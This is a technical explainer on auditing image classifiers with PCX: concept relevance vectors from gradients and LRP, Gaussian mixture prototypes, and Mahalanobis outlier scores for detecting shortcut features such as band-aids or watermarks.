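# Clustering Concept Relevance Vectors into Prototypes to Audit a Classifier

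## What a concept relevance vector measures

Prototype auditing checks how a trained neural network arrives at its answers. For every training image of a class, an auditor computes a list of numbers that measure how much each of the network's internal features contributed to the answer. Images with similar lists form a cluster, and the centre of the cluster, its prototype, represents one typical way the network reaches that class. The auditor can then score a new answer by how far its list is from the prototypes. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) gave the approach its present form in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* and named it Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX).

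An auditor needs to know which features a classifier uses, because it can score well on test images while relying on the wrong ones. For example, in photographs used to train classifiers to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that have learned this association and count a band-aid as evidence against cancer. The band-aid is then a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Test images from the same source usually carry the same association, so using the shortcut raises the test score.

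Some shortcuts are harder to spot than a band-aid. Pahde and colleagues also cite pneumonia-detection networks that recognised which hospital system had taken the X-ray, because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals. A slight shift in colour or brightness from a particular scanner can also be a shortcut, even though it doesn't appear as an object in the image. A dermatologist's pen mark on the skin has a medical meaning but doesn't affect whether the lesion is malignant.

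### Channels, activations and concepts

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. They process an image in a sequence of steps called layers, and each convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. A channel holds the responses, or activations, of one small filter at every position in the image. VGG-16, a standard network, has 13 convolutional layers. The last one has 512 channels, each a 14 by 14 grid, for a total of about 100,000 activations per image.

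A concept here is an internal feature treated as one unit of meaning, such as "fur" or "red". PCX treats each channel as one concept. Dreyer and colleagues also give a more general form, in which a layer's activations are $\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\nu}$. The columns of $\mathbf{U}$ are directions in activation space, and $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ gives the amount of each direction present, so one concept can involve several channels. They use one direction per channel for simplicity and because the reconstruction is then exact. Treating a channel as one concept is debatable, since some channels respond to several unrelated things.

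Activations show which features the network detects in an image, but not whether those features affected its output. Relevance is a signed score meant to measure how much a feature contributed to one output of the network on one input.

### Relevance from gradients

The simplest way to compute relevance is to multiply each activation by a gradient. Cut the network at the chosen layer, and call the upper part $g_k$: it takes the activations $A$ and returns the score for class $k$. The relevance of channel $i$ is then

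$$\nu_i = \sum_{u,v} A_{iuv}\,\frac{\partial g_k(A)}{\partial A_{iuv}},$$

where $u$ and $v$ run over the positions in the grid. The derivative gives the rate at which the class score rises as that activation rises. Multiplied by the activation itself, it estimates how much of the score would disappear if the activation dropped to zero, an interpretation that Shrikumar and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, spell out. The usual name for the method is input-times-gradient, the "input" here being whatever enters the upper part of the network.

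An invented example shows the arithmetic. A layer has four channels, each with a single position, and the class in question is "dog".

| Channel | Activation | Gradient of the "dog" score | Relevance | Normalised relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.50 |
| snout | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| water | 4 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.17 |
| grass | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the concept relevance vector, which divides each relevance by the sum of the absolute values, 6. Grass is the most active channel but has zero relevance, because the picture contains plenty of grass but the "dog" score does not respond to it. Water is almost as active and counts slightly against "dog". Fur is less than half as active as grass but has the largest share of the relevance.

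The same thing happens in real networks. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examined four channels in a late layer of a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons or keys. On a picture of a remote control, all four were active. Channels 7 and 94, which represent round buttons, had positive relevance for "remote control". Channel 357, which represents rectangular keyboard keys, had negative relevance, and channel 446 had no relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. Channel 446 was relevant to a third class, "typewriter keyboard". Someone looking only at activations could easily have merged the four channels as near-duplicates, even though the network used their differences to tell the classes apart.

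However, a concept can have a zero in the vector and still affect the score. Suppose a score depends on one activation $a$ through $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - a)$. The function $\max(0, z)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which most convolutional networks apply after each layer. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At $a = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient and the relevance are both zero, but setting $a$ to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues raised this objection to gradient methods. A ReLU at zero passes no gradient back, although the fact that it is at zero may carry information.

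### Relevance by splitting the score

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works more like bookkeeping. It treats the class score as a fixed sum and divides it among the neurons that produced it. (In a convolutional layer, a neuron is one position in one channel.) The chosen class starts with a relevance equal to its own score, and all other classes start with zero. From there the procedure moves down one layer at a time. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds neuron $j$ through a weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the total arriving at $j$ is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$. Neuron $j$ then passes down its relevance $R_j$ in proportion to the contributions:

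$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

The relevance shares each neuron passes back add up to its own relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. In the dog example, if the four channels feed the "dog" output directly, they contribute 3, 2, −1 and 0 to its score of 4, and the rule assigns them those same values as relevances.

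Under the same formula, an input that opposes the total at $j$ receives relevance of the opposite sign to $R_j$. So if $j$ counts against the class, a feature that reduces $j$ receives positive relevance, which seems right.

The rule misbehaves when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives 3 from one input and −2.9 from another. The total is 0.1, and the shares come out at 30 and −29. They still add up to 1, but nobody would want to read them. The epsilon rule therefore adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

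$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the shares shrink to 15 and −14.5. They now add up to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. A realistic $\varepsilon$ is much smaller, but some of the effect remains. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the constant can add noise or dampen the explanation, especially where the denominator is small. Relevance is also lost through bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its totals. When $z_j$ includes a bias, part of the relevance goes to the bias and does not reach the layer below.

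### Why the two methods nearly agree

In a network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, LRP with $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the same numbers as input-times-gradient. The argument goes down layer by layer. Write $f$ for the class score, and suppose that the two methods already agree at the upper layer, so that $R_j = a_j\,\partial f/\partial a_j$ for every neuron $j$ there. If $z_j$ is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so $a_j = z_j$ and $R_j = z_j\,\partial f/\partial z_j$. Putting this into the splitting rule makes $z_j$ cancel:

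$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\; z_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

If $z_j$ is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and both methods pass no relevance down through $j$. At the top, the relevance is the class score, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, so both methods start from the same value. Multiplying by a gradient is a simpler way to compute the same result because it requires no division and no $\varepsilon$.

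Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a more general version. They showed that LRP with the epsilon rule is equivalent to input-times-gradient if the derivative $f'(z)$ at each nonlinearity is replaced by the ratio of output to input, $f(z)/z$. For a ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. They differ greatly for a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so the ratio grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero, and in their experiments the relevance concentrated on a few features and lost most of its meaning. Networks that use sigmoids as gates, multiplying one signal by another, need a separate rule. Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation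 and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

The measurements in the PCX paper fit this theory quite well. Dreyer and colleagues built prototypes from both kinds of relevance and scored them on five criteria. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which use ReLUs, the scores never differ by more than half a point out of 100. For EfficientNet-B0, the gap reaches 20 points on one criterion, in favour of LRP, probably in large part because EfficientNet uses a smooth function in place of the ReLU.

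Other LRP rules are designed to depart from the gradient, because gradients become noisy in very deep networks and the epsilon rule inherits that noise. The $z^+$ rule counts only positive contributions, so an input that contributed negatively to a neuron gets none of its relevance. A common recipe applies $z^+$ in the convolutional layers and epsilon in the final, fully connected ones. Dreyer and colleagues tested such a composite but chose plain epsilon, while *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which presents another method for inspecting the features inside a network, uses a composite. Heydari and colleagues found that the epsilon rule did better when they deleted concepts in order of relevance and measured the change in output, but they point to other tests, of whether heatmaps land on the right object, where $z^+$ does better. The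 choice of rule changes the vector, so a reviewer should not compare vectors computed under different rules.

### From positions to one number per channel

Both methods produce one relevance for every position in every channel, but the vector needs one per channel. The PCX paper sums over positions, as in the first formula above. Heydari and colleagues, who extended PCX to drone footage of floods, do the same, with one vector for each detected car or flooded area. Pahde and colleagues instead describe PCX as working on "max-pooled" relevances, meaning that each channel keeps only its largest value, and they max-pool in their own experiments.

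Summing and max-pooling can rank different concepts first. If a texture channel has relevance 1 at each of four positions and a spot channel has relevance 3 at one position, summing ranks the texture first (4 against 3) and max-pooling ranks the spot first (3 against 1). Max-pooling also hides negative relevance, so a channel with relevance −2 at one position and 0 everywhere else gets a 0. Summing preserves conservation, so the entries still add up to the class score, apart from the relevance absorbed by biases and $\varepsilon$. However, positive relevance in one part of the image can cancel negative relevance in another.

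After pooling, Dreyer and colleagues divide the vector by the sum of its absolute values, so the entries can be read as percentages, as in the last column of the table. This discards the overall strength of the prediction, so a confident "dog" and a hesitant one have the same vector if the proportions between the concepts are the same. That seems reasonable for grouping predictions by how the network reached them, but it means the vector doesn't show when the total evidence was weak.

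One backward pass through the network yields the relevances for all layers at once, whereas methods such as SHAP, which perturb features and observe the result, need many forward passes for each image. This difference matters when an auditor wants vectors for an entire training set.

### Conditional on a class, and on a concept

A concept relevance vector is specific to one class, because the calculation starts from that class's score. If we explain the "sheep" score for the same dog picture, the four activations stay the same but the gradients can change. If the gradients are now 1, −1, 0 and 0.8, the relevances become 2, −1, 0 and 4, and grass, which had no relevance for "dog", is the main reason for "sheep". PCX computes each training image's vector for the image's own class, then fits a separate mixture of bell-shaped clusters to each class's vectors.

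Achtibat and colleagues introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which conditions LRP on a concept as well as an output class. It runs LRP from the "dog" output down to the chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel except "fur" to zero, then continues to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows where in the image the network detected the fur that counted towards "dog". An ordinary LRP heatmap is conditioned only on "dog" and adds together the contributions of all channels, so a bright patch around an animal's head could mean fur, eyes or colour. By conservation, the pixel values in the "fur" heatmap add up to the relevance of the fur channel, again apart from leaks. The heatmap therefore shows where in the image the relevance recorded in the vector is located. PCX clusters the vectors and uses the heatmaps only for illustration.

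Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, make the distinction precise with notation borrowed from probability. They define the relevance of a set of neurons as the share of the total that flows along paths through all of them. Ordinary LRP then computes $R(\text{pixel}, \text{class})$, an entry of the concept relevance vector is $R(\text{concept}, \text{class})$ before normalisation, and CRP computes $R(\text{pixel}, \text{concept}, \text{class})$. All three are joint quantities in this scheme. Xiong and colleagues keep the word "conditional" for a ratio, as with conditional probability:

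$$R(\text{concept} \mid \text{class}) = \frac{R(\text{concept}, \text{class})}{R(\text{class})}.$$

For the dog picture, this means dividing by the score of 4, which gives 0.75, 0.50, −0.25 and 0. These add up to 1, unlike the PCX values. But the ratios become unstable when support and opposition nearly cancel, because the score is then close to zero. Dividing by the sum of absolute values keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so it is probably safer for vectors that will be clustered.

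### Putting a picture to a channel

The vector doesn't show what channel 274 stands for. The older way to find out is Activation Maximization, which selects the images that activate the channel most so that a person can look for what they have in common. Achtibat and colleagues proposed Relevance Maximization, which ranks the images by the channel's relevance for a chosen class. CRP heatmaps can then be used to crop each image to the relevant part. In a VGG-16, the images on which channel 274 is most relevant for "dog" show fur, though that label is still a person's interpretation of a dozen or so images.

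Relevance depends on the class, so the same channel can have a different set of most relevant images for each class, which is the main benefit for an auditor. Achtibat and colleagues investigated a heatmap for the class "safe" in which the relevance lay on a band across the middle of the image, where there was a watermark. The most activating images for the channels responsible suggested white strokes of any kind, but their most relevant images showed that the network mainly used them for written characters. One of these channels, number 361, was also relevant for "mop", "screw", "whistle" and "can opener", and the images for those classes had similar faint watermarks. For "puma", though, the images showed whiskers, and for "spider web" they showed the web. Channel 361 is a shortcut for some classes but a valid feature for others, so deleting it might well make the network worse at recognizing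 the latter.

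## Fitting a mixture model and scoring new predictions

ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes with up to about 1,300 training images each. An auditor examining one class at the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 therefore has up to about 1,300 concept relevance vectors of 512 numbers each. PCX summarises these vectors as a probability distribution.

The average vector is the simplest summary of a class, but it can be misleading. Suppose half of the photographs in the class "flamingo" show birds standing in water, and the "water" channel has 40% of the relevance for these and none for the others. The average is 20%, which is wrong for every photograph. Dreyer and colleagues therefore fit a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions called components. Each component can cover a different prediction strategy, which is a recurring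 pattern in the concepts the network uses to predict the class.

### From vectors to prototypes

For class $k$ and a concept relevance vector $\boldsymbol{\nu}$, the mixture is

$$p^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, p_i^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}), \qquad p_i^k = \mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k).$$

The weights $\lambda_i^k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k$ is the centre of component $i$, and the covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k$ describes its spread. The diagonal entries of the matrix are the variances of each concept, and the other entries are the covariances of each pair of concepts. A covariance is positive if the two concepts tend to be above their averages in the same images.

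The procedure for one class has five steps:

1. Choose a layer. Compute the concept relevance vector of every training image of the class, conditional on that class, and normalise it.
2. Choose a number of prototypes and run k-means. This algorithm starts with that many centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes.
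3. Fit the GMM by expectation-maximisation, starting from the k-means centres.
4. Take the mean of each component as a prototype. The mean usually matches no real image exactly, so display the training images with the nearest vectors.
5. Count the training images nearest to each prototype, to show how common the strategy is.

Dreyer and colleagues show six images for each prototype, along with its count and its cosine similarity to the average vector of the class, which is 1 if the two vectors have the same proportions. In a VGG-16, the eight prototypes for "ice bear" included bears on ice, bears in water and bears against a grey background.

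As described, step 1 also includes training images that the network misclassifies. Their vectors explain the score for the correct label, not the label the network chose, so an auditor might reasonably leave them out.

### Expectation-maximisation

If we knew which component each vector came from, we could compute the mean and covariance of each group. Since we don't, expectation-maximisation starts with a guess at the components and works out how likely each is to have produced each vector. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the components, and repeats the two steps.

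The expectation step computes, for each vector $n$, the share of it that belongs to component $i$. The usual name for this share is the responsibility:

$$r_{ni} = \frac{\lambda_i\, p_i(\boldsymbol{\nu}_n)}{\sum_j \lambda_j\, p_j(\boldsymbol{\nu}_n)}.$$

The maximisation step then recomputes every component from the vectors, counting each one in proportion to its responsibility. With $N$ vectors in total and $N_i = \sum_n r_{ni}$,

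$$\lambda_i = \frac{N_i}{N}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_n r_{ni}\,\boldsymbol{\nu}_n, \qquad \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_n r_{ni}\,(\boldsymbol{\nu}_n - \boldsymbol{\mu}_i)(\boldsymbol{\nu}_n - \boldsymbol{\mu}_i)^\top.$$

For example, a mixture over a single concept might have two equally weighted components with means 0.1 and 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. An image with relevance 0.2 is one standard deviation from the lower mean and two from the upper one. The densities are in the ratio 0.607 to 0.135, so the responsibilities are 82% and 18%. The next maximisation step gives the image a weight of 0.82 for the lower component and 0.18 for the upper one, whereas k-means would assign it entirely to the lower one. With hundreds of concepts, small differences in fit add up, and most responsibilities are very close to 0 or 1. In practice, a GMM therefore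 improves on k-means mainly by adding covariance matrices.

Each round raises the likelihood of the training vectors or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure converges to a local maximum. This may not be the highest one, and a different starting point can lead to different prototypes. Starting from k-means makes a poor result less likely, as does running the fit several times and keeping the best result. The example in tgmm's *Gaussian Mixture Model (GMM) Usage, Analysis and Visualization*, the documentation of a PyTorch library, does the latter with five random starts.

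### Scoring a new prediction

When the network predicts class $k$ for a new image, the auditor computes the concept relevance vector for that class and takes the class log-likelihood,

$$L^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}) = \log p^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}).$$

A low value marks an outlier prediction, meaning that the network reached the class in a way that was rare among its training images. PCX uses only the mixture of the predicted class. The detector in PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm* works on activations and adds up the densities of all classes, so an input gets a bad score only if it is unusual for every class.

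To find the strategy that a prediction most resembles, PCX picks the single component with the highest density, searching the prototypes of all classes:

$$\rho^*(\boldsymbol{\nu}) = \operatorname{argmax}_{k,i}\, \log p_i^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}).$$

The weights $\lambda_i^k$ do not appear here, so a strategy that covers 60% of a class has no advantage over one that covers 2%.

The auditor can then subtract the prototype from the prediction:

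$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}) = \boldsymbol{\nu} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k.$$

A large positive entry in the difference vector means the network overused a concept compared with the prototype, and a large negative entry means the network underused it. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' examples, a VGG-16 correctly recognised an ostrich behind a fence, but the prediction had a low likelihood. The "fence" concept had far more relevance than in the nearest prototype, and concepts for the shape of the head had too little.

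This difference vector can be misleading in two ways. First, because the relevances are normalised, a new concept reduces the share of all the others. If a fence now accounts for 20% of the relevance, a concept that used to have 40% drops to 32% and looks underused, even if its contribution to the class score hasn't changed. Second, relevance can be negative. If a concept normally has −0.1 and now has −0.2, the difference is −0.1, which also looks like underuse, although the concept now counts more strongly against the class.

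### Unusual combinations

The likelihood depends on the size of the deviations and on whether they follow the usual correlation between concepts. Suppose a prototype for "dog" has a mean relevance of 0.4 for fur and 0.3 for snout. Each has a variance of 0.01, and their covariance is 0.006, so images with more relevance on fur usually have more on the snout too. New predictions at (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4) both have a Euclidean distance of 0.14 from the prototype's mean, but (0.5, 0.4) has a higher likelihood because it is above the mean for both concepts, while (0.5, 0.2) is above it for fur and below it for snout.

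The Mahalanobis distance $d$ takes this into account by putting the inverse of the covariance matrix between the two copies of the difference vector:

$$d^2 = \boldsymbol{\Delta}^\top \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1} \boldsymbol{\Delta}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0.006 \\ 0.006 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 156.25 & -93.75 \\ -93.75 & 156.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out gives one term for each concept and one for the combination:

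| Prediction | Fur | Snout | Combination | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | +1.875 | 5.0 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | −1.875 | 1.25 |

If the vectors follow this distribution, about 8% of ordinary predictions are at least as far out as (0.5, 0.2), and about 54% are at least as far out as (0.5, 0.4).

The squared distance is the part of the log-density that depends on the new prediction. For $n$ concepts,

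$$\log p_i^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d^2 + \log\det\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k + n\log 2\pi\right).$$

The determinant term is constant for each component and can be large. If one class has twice the variance of another in all 512 directions, its log-density at the centre is 177 lower. Log-likelihoods are therefore hard to compare between classes, because a score that is ordinary for one class may be extreme for another.

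With many concepts, the squared distance splits up in the same way as in the table:

$$d^2 = \sum_i \Delta_i^2\,(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1})_{ii} + \sum_{i \neq j} \Delta_i\,(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1})_{ij}\,\Delta_j.$$

Dreyer and colleagues propose this decomposition to find unusual combinations of concepts. The terms for single concepts are never negative. The terms for pairs can have either sign, and the largest positive ones indicate pairs of concepts whose usual relationship does not hold. A layer with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, which is too many to read, but the top few might be informative.

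The same mechanism gives less weight to deviations in directions in which the training images already vary a lot. A prediction at (0.2, 0.1) has the same squared distance as one at (0.5, 0.2), 5.0, although its Euclidean distance is twice as large. In that prediction, fur and snout have fallen from 70% of the relevance to 30%, so something else must account for the rest. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests 40 outlier detectors, including PCX, and suggests that this lower weight is why many of them miss ink marks whose colour differs from the skin lesions the network was trained on. In the paper's ResNet-18, the directions of activation space that best separated such ink from lesion-coloured ink tended to have high variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47. That correlation is moderate, and relevance vectors could behave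 differently from activations because they leave out features that don't affect the score.

### More numbers than images

So far we have assumed that the covariance matrix is known. A matrix for 512 concepts is symmetric, so it has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 distinct entries, and the mixture needs one matrix per component. An ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 images from which to estimate them. Dreyer and colleagues also use CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs with 5,994 training images for 200 species, or about 30 per class. They acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few data points.

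In some of these cases, the problem is worse than instability. A covariance matrix estimated from $N$ vectors shows variation in at most $N-1$ directions, just as three points always lie on a plane. With 30 images, at least 483 of the 512 directions have no estimated variance. An ImageNet class with eight equally large components has about 160 images in each, which leaves about 350 directions without estimated variance. The determinant is then zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

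A single component fitted to 1,300 images avoids that problem, but the estimate is still poor. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of the training vectors from their own mean is always 512, because the covariance is computed from those same vectors. For new vectors from the same Gaussian distribution, the expected value is (1,301 × 512) / 786, or about 850. The component overfits the training sample, so ordinary new images look far too unusual.

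Normalisation causes a separate problem that more data would not solve. The absolute values in each vector add up to 1. If every concept keeps the same sign across the class, and $s_i = \pm 1$ is the sign of concept $i$, then

$$\sum_i s_i \nu_i = 1$$

for every image. All the vectors lie on one plane, and the variance perpendicular to it is zero. With just two positive concepts, the vectors might be (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3). Whatever one concept gains the other loses, so the covariance is minus the variance and the determinant is zero. In real networks, some concepts do change sign between images, and the vectors then lie on several planes that meet at angles, which usually makes the matrix invertible again. But a channel that has zero relevance on every image of the class also has zero variance, with the same effect.

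The standard remedy is a regulariser, a small constant that the software adds to every variance. PyTorch-OOD uses $10^{-6}$ by default, and the tgmm example uses $10^{-10}$. Even $10^{-6}$ can matter, because the entries of a normalised vector are small. With 512 concepts, their average absolute value is 1/512, or about 0.002. If the standard deviation is about as large, the variance is about $4 \times 10^{-6}$, and a regulariser of $10^{-6}$ increases it by a quarter. In a direction without any estimated variance, the regulariser is the whole variance. A deviation of 0.01 in such a direction adds 100 to the squared distance if the regulariser is $10^{-6}$, and a million if it is $10^{-10}$.

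Suppose a concept that had positive relevance in every training image has a relevance of −0.01 in a new one. The sum above drops from 1 to 0.98, which puts the new vector 0.02/√512, or about 0.0009, away from the plane. This adds 0.8 to the squared distance with a regulariser of $10^{-6}$, which hardly matters. With $10^{-10}$ it adds about 7,800, so one small change of sign makes the prediction an extreme outlier.

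The PCX paper gives formulas for full covariance matrices but does not mention a regulariser, so anyone reproducing its scores has to take the value from the released code. That value would be worth reporting with the results, since in this setting it may affect the score more than the data do.

A different remedy is to estimate fewer numbers. scikit-learn, the Python library that Dreyer and colleagues cite for the k-means start, offers four types of covariance matrix:

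| Type | Assumption | Entries, one component | Entries, eight components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Each component has its own matrix | 131,328 | 1,050,624 |
| Tied | All components share one matrix | 131,328 | 131,328 |
| Diagonal | Concepts vary independently | 512 | 4,096 |
| Spherical | All concepts have the same variance | 1 | 8 |

An example in the library's documentation compares the four covariance types on measurements of iris flowers, with a quarter of the data held out. According to LabEx's tutorial on that example, *Gaussian Mixture Model Covariances*, full matrices tend to overfit small datasets. Each flower has only four measurements, so a full matrix has ten distinct entries.

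A diagonal matrix is much easier to estimate, but it can't detect unusual combinations. In the dog example, it would give (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4) the same squared distance of 2. A single matrix shared by all classes could still detect them, and it could be estimated from all 5,994 bird photographs. But sharing a matrix assumes that concepts vary together in the same way for every species, which seems doubtful, since the reason for having prototypes is that strategies differ.

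*NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025), a related method for medical images, uses a distance without covariances. It reduces the relevance vectors to the directions with the most variance, using principal component analysis (PCA), and computes one mean per class. The main part of its score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. This is far more stable, but PCA can discard the directions that reveal a broken relationship. If we reduced the dog example to its one direction of greatest variance, in which fur and snout rise together, the odd prediction (0.5, 0.2) would land exactly on the prototype.

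Dreyer and colleagues tested both a Euclidean distance and the full likelihood on inputs from unrelated datasets. Surprisingly, given these objections, the likelihood did slightly better on average, even on CUB-200 with its 30 images per class. A likely explanation is that with so few images, the score mostly measures how far a new vector lies outside the flat region spanned by the training vectors, since the variance is tiny in directions leading out of that region. Photographs of things other than birds probably lie well outside it. If so, the score can detect unrelated inputs well even when the individual covariances mean very little, and an auditor should be wary of reading the pairwise terms as explanations.

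### Choosing the number of prototypes

Dreyer and colleagues choose the number of prototypes by hand. They mostly use eight per class to look for strategies in the data, but only one to test the detection of unrelated inputs, so the mixture in those tests is a single Gaussian. They leave automatic selection to future work.

The textbook approach is an information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) selects the model with the lowest value of

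$$-2\log \hat{L} + q\log N,$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the training vectors, $q$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of images. For 512 concepts with full matrices, one more component adds 131,841 parameters. With 1,300 images, it has to raise the log-likelihood by about 364 per image to pay for itself, which sounds like a strong argument for a single prototype.

But the likelihood is unreliable here. A component with fewer images than concepts can shrink its variance towards zero in the empty directions, and only the regulariser limits how far its density grows. Lowering the regulariser from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-10}$ raises the log-density at the training images by 4.6 for each empty direction. With 350 empty directions, that is about 1,600 per image, more than four times the penalty. A constant unrelated to the network could therefore determine whether BIC is best for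 one prototype or for many. BIC makes more sense with diagonal matrices, where an extra component has 1,025 parameters and needs a log-likelihood gain of only 2.8 per image.

Another option, which Dreyer and colleagues mention, is an infinite mixture. It sets no limit on the number of components and adds one when a vector fits none of the existing ones well. In the most common version, the prior probability that vector $n$ starts a new component is $\alpha/(n-1+\alpha)$, so the user chooses $\alpha$ instead of the number of components. For 1,300 images, the prior expected number of components is about 8 if $\alpha = 1$ and about 28 if $\alpha = 5$. The data can override the prior, but with 512 dimensions the result also depends heavily on the assumed spread of a new component. A simpler alternative is to start with too many components and remove those with small weights. *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed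 Prototypes with Generative Modelling* (2023) does this for a classifier that has Gaussian prototypes built in from the start.

Removing small components could be a mistake in an audit, because the component for a shortcut that affects 1% of a class also has a small weight. In ImageNet's "carton" class, for example, some photographs show cats sitting in cartons, and the network uses cat features to recognise the carton. With few prototypes, these images appear only as a group of outliers, but they get their own prototype when the number increases.

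Stability is perhaps a better guide to the number of prototypes. Dreyer and colleagues fit prototypes repeatedly on different subsets of the training images, match each prototype to its closest counterpart in the other fits, and measure how similar the pairs are. An auditor could add prototypes as long as the same ones keep appearing across fits. High stability alone is weak evidence for a given number, though, because a single prototype is just the average of the class and hardly changes between subsets.

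It also helps to watch which images move to a different prototype when the number of prototypes changes. Lapuschkin (2024), a co-author of PCX, describes this in a talk as a way to explore hierarchies of subclasses. For the class "fireboat" in a VGG-16, a single prototype shows boats spraying a little water. Two prototypes separate the boats that spray from those that don't, and with four, the prototypes also begin to differ in the strength of the fountains. A split is probably worth keeping if a person can recognise what distinguishes the groups, but there may be no single correct number of prototypes.

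Finding rare strategies requires many small components, but these contain far too few images to estimate a full covariance matrix. For example, a shortcut in 1% of an ImageNet class affects only 13 images. It seems sensible to fit the mixture twice, as Dreyer and colleagues in effect do, with many prototypes for a person to inspect and one or very few for the outlier score.

### From a score to a flag

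A log-likelihood of, say, 2,100 has no meaning by itself, so the auditor needs a threshold below which the system flags a prediction. Dreyer and colleagues vary the threshold over its whole range instead of fixing one. They plot the share of outliers caught against the share of ordinary predictions wrongly flagged, and report the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier has a lower log-likelihood than a randomly chosen ordinary prediction. It is a fair way to compare methods, but a system in use needs a single threshold.

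The usual threshold lets a fixed share of ordinary predictions pass. Chhetri and colleagues describe one that passes 95% of images from the familiar classes. For PCX, this would mean computing the log-likelihoods of ordinary images and setting the threshold at their 5th percentile, separately for each class because the scales differ.

The auditor has to set the threshold using images that were not used to fit the mixture. If the vectors followed a 512-dimensional Gaussian with known covariance, 95% of them would have a squared distance below 566. Most training images would fall below that limit. But with a covariance estimated from 1,300 images, new images of the same class would average about 850, so the system would flag nearly all of them. For a bird species with 30 photographs, setting images aside takes them from a fit that is already short of data. Even with 20 set aside, the 5% mark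 would fall near the lowest score, so it would depend on one or two photographs.

False alarms can also outnumber real problems. Suppose a system makes 10,000 predictions, and 20 of them rely on a rare shortcut. A threshold that flags 5% of the ordinary predictions might catch all 20, but it would also raise about 500 false alarms, so only one flag in 26 would be a real problem. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false alarms but will miss some of the predictions that rely on the shortcut. The better choice depends on how harmful a missed error is and how many predictions someone can check by hand.

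### Typical and correct

A high likelihood means that the network reached its answer in a way that was common among the training images of the predicted class. It doesn't measure whether the label is right or the reason for it is valid. If many training images have wrong labels, or if the network uses a shortcut on many of them, EM fits a component to those images as it would to any others, and new predictions of the same kind get a high likelihood.

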